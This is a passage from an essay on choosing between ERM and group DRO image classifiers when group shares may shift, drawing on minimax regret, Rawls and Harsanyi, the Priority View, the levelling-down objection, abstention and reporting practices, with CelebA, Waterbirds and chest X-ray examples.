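Minimax regret, which Agarwal and Zhang use as a training objective, can also guide a choice between finished models. Savage set it out in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). In the example, group DRO could turn out 3.2 points worse than ERM, while ERM could turn out at most 1.6 points worse than group DRO, so the rule favors ERM. With two models and one uncertain share, the rule reduces to comparing the midpoint of that share's range with the break-even share. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter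 10* (2010) recommend it for elected decision-makers who may have to justify a choice afterwards. In the preface to the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, however, Savage counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of frequentist statistics.

The priority rule comes from moral philosophy. *Equality or priority* (Parfit, 1991) describes the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. With a logarithm for $\phi$, the break-even share falls from 6.8% to 4.6%, and with $-1/a_g$ it falls to 2.9%. Giving priority to the worse off is different from setting $k$ above one to account for errors that do more harm. A missed tumour does more harm than a false alarm whoever the patient is, while priority gives extra weight to a harm of the same size if the person was worse off to begin with.

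### A changing mix and a fixed population

If the engineer knows the mix and expects it to stay the same, $\mathcal{M}$ contains only that mix. Expected accuracy, maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret then all favour the model with the highest average accuracy on that mix. For CelebA's own mix, that model is ERM. An engineer who still chose group DRO would have to justify it by the harm that errors do, or by the unfairness of making the same people bear them every time, rather than by uncertainty about the mix.

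Fairness is not at issue in the Waterbirds dataset, because misclassifying a bird is not unfair to it. Someone who moves wildlife cameras from a forest to the coast has the problem of forecasting how the images will change. A hospital has a fairness problem if its patients stay the same but its classifier misses disease more often in one ethnic group. Satellite maps of Africa may involve both problems, because the images have changed over time and the people who rely on the maps may have little say in how developers train the classifier.

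Monitoring can help with a shift in group shares, but it doesn't help a small group whose share never changes. An engineer who worries about a shift can deploy the ERM network, check a random sample of incoming images each month, and switch networks if the rare group's share approaches the break-even point. A sample of 500 images would measure a share near 6.8% to within about 2.2 points.

### The moral case for the worst-off

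John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* that people who did not know what position they would have in society would choose its principles by maximin, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. If the same reasoning applies to classifiers, someone who does not know which group they will belong to should choose group DRO, because it minimizes the loss on the worst group, such as blond men in CelebA.

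Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions and that people choosing without knowing who they will be should maximise expected utility instead. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone in the CelebA test set has a 0.9% chance of being a blond man, and the ERM network is more likely than the robustly trained one to classify their hair colour correctly.

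The kind of case Harsanyi had in mind is easy to construct for classifiers. Suppose an alternative to the group DRO network classifies 88.4% of every group correctly. Maximin favours the alternative because the worst group gains 0.1 points, although everyone else loses 3.4. With CelebA's group proportions, the alternative makes about 3,800 extra errors for each one it prevents. Harsanyi also objected that Rawls's theory would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who enjoys good fortune, even reasonably good health. In a hospital, a strict worst-group rule would ignore any improvement for patients outside the group with the lowest accuracy.

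Better decision theory may not settle the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that they were modelling different moral ideals. Rawls left out probabilities to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi assumed equal chances to represent impersonality. Using the break-even calculation already means accepting Harsanyi's approach, because it lets one person's gain offset another's loss.

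Rawls and the Priority View are both concerned with people who are badly off, so applying either to group accuracies requires showing that the group on which a classifier does worst is also badly off. It may not be, as with blond male celebrities. The argument for giving priority to the worst group is much stronger when a diagnostic tool does worst on patients who already receive poor care.

Even when the worst-classified group is also disadvantaged, priority allows trade-offs that maximin forbids. Parfit discusses a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel in which one can help either of two children, and the worse-off child would benefit less. Nagel held that helping the worse-off child is more urgent, but that other considerations may outweigh this urgency. For a classifier, that suggests a finite value of $k$ above one.

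### The objection to levelling down

Group DRO on CelebA does not level down, because the worst group gains 47 points. A fairness penalty on HAM10000 did level down, because it narrowed the gap between age groups but lowered AUROC in both. Neither Maximin nor the Priority View gives a reason to prefer such a model. Someone who values equality in itself does have a reason to prefer it, even though it is worse for everyone.

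Parfit objected to telic egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself, because it implies that a world in which everyone is equally badly off is in one respect better than a world in which some people are better off. He distinguished this view from deontic egalitarianism, which holds that inequality is unjust. A deontic egalitarian might object to how an accuracy gap between two groups arose, for instance because a developer collected little data from one of them, without wanting to close the gap by making the other group's results worse.

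Egalitarians can reply that equality is only one value among several, so levelling down is always worse all things considered. Parfit (2012) rejected this defence, arguing that a theory can also be implausible in what it counts as making an outcome better in any respect. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* maintains that egalitarians can resist the objection, and *Why Levelling Down could be Worse for Prioritarianism than for Egalitarianism* (2008) uses it against the Priority View. Moderate egalitarians and prioritarians would usually both advise an engineer against deploying a model that is worse for every group.

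Mittelstadt and colleagues apply the levelling-down objection to machine learning, where they object to losses for the better-off group that aren't needed for any gain to the worse-off one. They argue that such losses harm people arbitrarily where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in medicine, and that imposing them shows a lack of equal concern and can stigmatise groups. They add that levelling down defeats the purpose of equality law, which is to improve the position of disadvantaged people, and doesn't meet the aims of many theories of distributive justice. They conclude that developers can rarely justify levelling down in practice, partly because developers don't collect the measurements needed to justify it.

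The argument is persuasive for medical diagnosis, where a worse diagnosis for one patient doesn't help another. It is less persuasive for hiring or lending, where people compete for jobs or loans. If a classifier wrongly favours applicants from one group, lowering their acceptance rate may free places for others, so a loss for that group need not be wasteful. The condition that a loss be unnecessary is also hard to check for a neural network, because retraining changes every group's accuracy at once. Showing that a loss was avoidable requires finding a model that does at least as well for the worse-off group and better for the others.

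As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" with minimum rate constraints, which require a system to reach an acceptable rate for every group. This is the capped objective of Diana and colleagues, with a floor on each group's rate instead of a cap on its loss. In medicine, the floor might be the share of each group's cancers that a screening programme must find. A developer choosing among Seo and Han's ERM, scaled ERM and group DRO networks on CelebA would pick group DRO for any floor from 35% to 88%, so they could choose without settling on an exact number.

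A floor removes the incentive to harm the better-off group, but reaching it may still leave others worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention a health authority that can afford to screen only a fixed percentage of the population. If it has to invite more people from one group to find more cancers in that group, it has fewer places for everyone else.

### Abstaining when the classifier is unsure

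Before accepting a loss of average accuracy, a developer might let the classifier pass its least certain cases to a person. This usually raises average accuracy on the remaining cases, but Jones and colleagues found that it can widen the accuracy gaps between groups.

They explain this with the margin, which is the classifier's confidence, counted as negative when its prediction is wrong. Abstaining removes the examples with margins near zero. They prove that for a common class of symmetric margin distributions, including the normal, abstaining more often raises a group's accuracy if it started above 50% and lowers it if it started below.

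Suppose the CelebA margins were normally distributed with the same spread in every group, and the classifier abstained whenever its confidence was below one standard deviation. ERM would abstain on 67% of blond men and 25% of everyone else. Its accuracy would fall from 41.1% to 33.5% on blond men and rise from 95.3% to 99.5% on everyone else. With group DRO, accuracy on blond men would rise from 88.3% to 97.6%. The real margins are not exactly normal, but accuracy moved in these directions in the experiments.

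Jones and colleagues arranged one set of chest X-rays so that 90% of the training images showed either both fluid around the lung and a support device, such as a chest drain, or neither. Patients with fluid but no device made up 4.9% of the training images and tended to be the worst group. They are also the patients doctors most need to find, because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

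The researchers compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but abstained without regard to group. On these X-rays, the real classifier did significantly worse on the worst group at every confidence threshold. So abstention works better alongside group DRO than in place of it. The experiments don't account for what happens after the classifier abstains, which could be a delay for the patient or, if a specialist takes over, a better diagnosis.

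### Separate models and more data

A separate model for each group would avoid the trade-off, but only if the group label is available before prediction. Sagawa and colleagues assume it isn't. On CelebA it can't be, because the group "blond men" is defined partly by hair colour, which the network is supposed to predict.

A developer could train one model for men and another for women, which would make sex useless as a cue, but class imbalance would remain. Blond men are 2.0% of the men in the training set, so a model that labeled every man dark-haired would be 98% accurate on men and wrong about every blond one. Each model would also have less data, which is probably one reason for the losses Tan and colleagues found when they trained separate classifiers on Waterbirds.

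Adding group labels may help more than changing the training objective. In the CelebA experiments of Lokhande and colleagues, group DRO with labels for only some of the training images did about as well on blond men as ERM, which reached 45%. With labels for all the images, group DRO reached 80%. Their own method for partial labels improved on group DRO with the same labels by 9%. Average accuracy was above 90% for every method. Labelling the remaining images would therefore have helped blond men much more than switching to the new method, and would not have required new photographs.

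Imprecise labels can still be useful. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex with a related one, whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups. It reached 86.7% when it used sex, and ERM with the same regularisation reached 37.8%.

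The developer needs new images for testing as well as training. Measuring an accuracy near 88% to within two points takes about 1,000 photographs of blond men, and CelebA's test set has 180. Finding 1,000 would mean labelling about 110,000 random photographs, so a targeted search would be far less work. Because that search overrepresents blond men, the developer has to weight them by their natural frequency when computing average accuracy.

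### What to report

A paper or model card should give the accuracy of every group, the number of test examples behind each figure, and the weights used in the average. Readers can then compute the accuracy for their own mix of groups. The CelebA break-even calculation needed an assumption about the other three groups because the main results include only the average and worst-group accuracy. The weights matter because group proportions vary between test sets. *HSFM* (2026) includes a version of CelebA with 100 test images from each group, so blond men make up 25% of an unweighted average over those images.

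Each group's change from ERM is more informative than the gap between groups, because the gap can narrow even when both groups get worse. If a system may abstain, developers should also report accuracy and abstention rates for each group. Jones and colleagues warn that abstention can seem to work well when nobody checks group accuracies.

The ERM baseline should have its thresholds tuned on the same validation data as the robust method. On Waterbirds, Seo and Han's group DRO network lost 1.4 points of average accuracy and gained 11.7 on the worst group relative to unscaled ERM. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for every model, group DRO breaks even when they make up 12% of the images. Against ERM with tuned thresholds, the gain shrinks to 6.4 points and the break-even share rises to 19%. A user who expected a share of 15% would choose group DRO over the untuned baseline but not over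 the tuned one.

Developers should also publish the whole frontier they found, with results from several training runs, because users with different forecasts or moral views will prefer different trade-offs. If Phan and colleagues had reported only the CLIP model with the best worst-group accuracy, readers would not have seen the setting that lost just 0.4 points of average accuracy.
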